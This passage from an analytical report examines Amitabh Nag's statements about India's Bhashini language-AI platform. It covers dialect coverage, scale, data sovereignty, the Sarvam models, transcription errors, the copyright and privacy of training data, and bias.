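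Nag spoke on 3 December at the Global Technology Summit, which the think tank Carnegie India held with the foreign ministry. He argued that people keep contributing data when they can see a use for it, and gave telephone services and job searches in local languages as examples, IANS reported.

### Public infrastructure and voice

Nag told Swissnex in an undated interview that language AI has to be public infrastructure because "by definition it must be used by everyone". He said the same service can then support education, health care, banking and insurance. He added that many people break rules because they do not know them, so information in their own language would improve compliance.

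The need for universal access alone does not show that the state should provide a service, since private companies run many telephone networks. But companies have little reason to serve languages spoken by few people or by poor people, and speakers in Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity* argued for public and philanthropic funding on those grounds. The argument is convincing for Bodo or Bhili but weaker for Hindi, for which Google and the Indian company Sarvam already sell good speech recognition.

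A national system can also harm the variety it is meant to protect. Speaking about language AI in general, Leki Choden, a technology practitioner from Bhutan, told Saumya Kalia that a language with a different accent and vocabulary in each valley "gets flattened into one 'official' digital version". Nag partly answered this concern on 20 February 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Digital Democracy Leveraging the Bhashini Stack* (2026), he said that older digital systems relied on standards and excluded outliers, whereas diversity is part of the design of language AI. But he expected developers to define those differences step by step until they "start becoming standards". He did not say who would decide which form of a language became the standard.

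Nag's stated aim, that "no language is left behind", is still far off. Bhashini covers 36 languages in text. Shaastra, an IIT Madras magazine, describes a woman from the Ho tribe who interprets for an NGO and could not find a model that could translate *gein*, a Ho word for mushrooms, into Hindi.

Nag told Swissnex that voice makes technology accessible to people who cannot read. In December 2024 he gave the related example of converting railway manuals into audio for people with visual impairments, according to Business Today. Construction World reported that Jitin Prasada, a junior minister at the ministry, told parliament in March 2026 that Bhashini's voice tools had already improved access for people with little or no literacy.

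Ariane Ahildur, a senior official in Germany's development ministry who spoke after Nag on 20 February, raised the main objection. Ahildur supports voice AI but warned that it could become "an instrument for exclusion" if it did not work in local languages and dialects. The high error rates for Bhojpuri and for Chhattisgarhi-speaking migrants suggest this is already a risk. Nag's answer is to keep improving the system, which will help later users but not the people whose speech it gets wrong today.

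### Scale and other countries

Asked in December 2024 whether India could lead the world in AI, Nag cited its record of running public services at scale. At the same event, he said that "the use case determines" whether small, medium or large language models suit India, Business Today reported. In *Bhashini*, a separate interview published by India Business & Trade, he said that innovation comes from deployment.

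India's success with passports and digital payments only partly supports this. Those systems collect the same information in the same form from every user. Nag said in February 2026 that language AI has to cope with differences that earlier digital systems could exclude. India's experience with procurement and national rollouts should carry over to language AI, but it will not make a model process dialects correctly.

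Another of Kalia's interviewees, Aindriya, argues that scale is the wrong goal and that communities should lead data collection. When Swissnex raised a similar point, Nag replied that the number of languages is itself a problem of scale, and that people whose languages are missing ask for them. This is a reasonable answer for communities that are organised or have a willing state government, but small groups with neither advantage could wait a long time for their languages to be added.

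Nag also believes that Bhashini's approach suits other countries, especially those whose languages lack a script or enough digital data. He told Swissnex that some countries had begun to ask how India was doing it, and in February 2026 he said Southeast Asia and Africa could reuse Bhashini's standards and toolkits. The Nepal agreement is the first practical step in the public record for 2026.

Cost could prevent poorer countries from copying Bhashini. On a panel with Nag, Prasanta Ghosh, a speech researcher at the Indian Institute of Science, questioned "brute force" collection. Ghosh's team had worked on four dialects of Telugu. A team can record the sounds the dialects share in one region and then collect only what is distinctive in the others, instead of recording, say, 1,000 hours in each. Ghosh said this reduces time and cost, but admitted that the modelling methods it needs are not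 yet well established. Nag said field collection would continue, alongside cheaper data from products already in use. A country with a small budget would probably do better to start with Ghosh's method.

### Sovereignty and the Sarvam models

A sovereign model is one that a country builds and controls itself to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. Nag's remarks on the subject are brief. In July 2025 he described Bhashini as "built for us, by us", according to Republic's *BHASHINI CEO Amitabh Nag Outlines Vision for AI-Driven Language Inclusion* (2025). At the launch of VoicERA he said that "India owns its voice".

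By February 2026, Bhashini had moved to a cloud run by the Indian company Yotta, which says it transferred more than 200 tebibytes of data without loss. Nag presented the move as a benefit to the platform. According to News On AIR (2026), Abhishek Singh went further, concluding that India could build and secure its own AI systems.

In March 2026, DIBD made open models from Sarvam available on the platform. Sarvam is one of 12 startups that the government selected under the IndiaAI Mission. Officials present it as a maker of AI designed for India, as in the Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026). DIBD did not name the models, and they may not include Sarvam Audio, the commercial system that did well in the telephone test.

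The official announcement claimed "absolute data sovereignty" and independence from the big foreign cloud companies. It also said Bhashini had processed its 6 billion inferences using NVCF, a service from the American chipmaker NVIDIA. Nag's statement in *Digital India BHASHINI Division enables availability of advanced AI models* did not claim data sovereignty or independence. He said open models and large computing capacity would help developers build reliable services on one national platform.

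At the event for the handheld device, Singh had more realistically defined sovereignty as having a choice of technologies, since no country controls every layer of AI, from energy and chips to applications. On that view, the Sarvam models help because they add an option, and NVIDIA's service is a problem only if Bhashini could not replace it.

The issue became more urgent in June 2026, when the US government directed the AI company Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models. Shaastra reported that Indian developers and analysts called for independent infrastructure. Nag has made no known public comment on that episode, or on whether India needs a large general-purpose model of its own.

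### Errors, privacy and bias

Nag has been more open about errors. On 20 February 2026 he said that AI systems carry "no guarantee, no warranty" and may need upgrading within three to six months. In his view, the audience decides whether a system is good enough. He recalled that several ministries assessing a complaint-handling system disagreed about which model was better. He accepted that some settings, such as court hearings, need exact text.

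Ghosh agreed that word error rate can be too strict. Two people who lived three kilometres apart had transcribed the same recording differently, so a machine's transcript can be scored as wrong even when many people would accept it. But Ghosh wanted more testing, with human judges, checks on the final application and a single national leaderboard under Bhashini. This is a better safeguard than audience approval, because a listener can be satisfied with a fluent translation that is wrong. Nag said the same day that Bhashini's dashboards show how long each inference takes and who is using the service, but he did not mention any that track wrong answers.

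His ideas for gathering data raise copyright and privacy questions. He suggested using material already online, such as YouTube videos, and the corrections that staff make to AI output in company or government systems, including email. Thomas Vallianeth, a lawyer on the panel, called it a "common myth" that anything public is free to use, because someone may still own the copyright. He advised developers to check ownership from the start and to avoid storing personal data. In his answer, Nag discussed vetting such data for quality but did not address consent or confidentiality.

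Two months later, Kumar and Mukherjee (2026), who are consultants to Bhashini, gave a more cautious account in *AI's English Problem*. They wrote that Bhashini works with linguists, universities and publishers instead of scraping websites without permission. The two accounts are compatible, since Nag was describing a possible source and there is no evidence that Bhashini has trained models on YouTube videos. In a January 2026 release, the government described Bhashini's standards as being for "ethical, inclusive, and scalable data creation" (Press Information Bureau, 2026).

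Nag's comments on bias are about including more languages and dialects. He has said little about which groups the current models serve worst, or who is responsible when an error causes harm. Harleen Kaur of the research group Digital Futures Lab raised bias and accountability when presenting *Building an Open and Responsible Voice Technology Ecosystem*. The report thanks Nag for his support, but this does not show that he accepts all its recommendations. He has no known public position on wider questions of AI safety, such as the misuse of more capable systems or the loss of human control over them.
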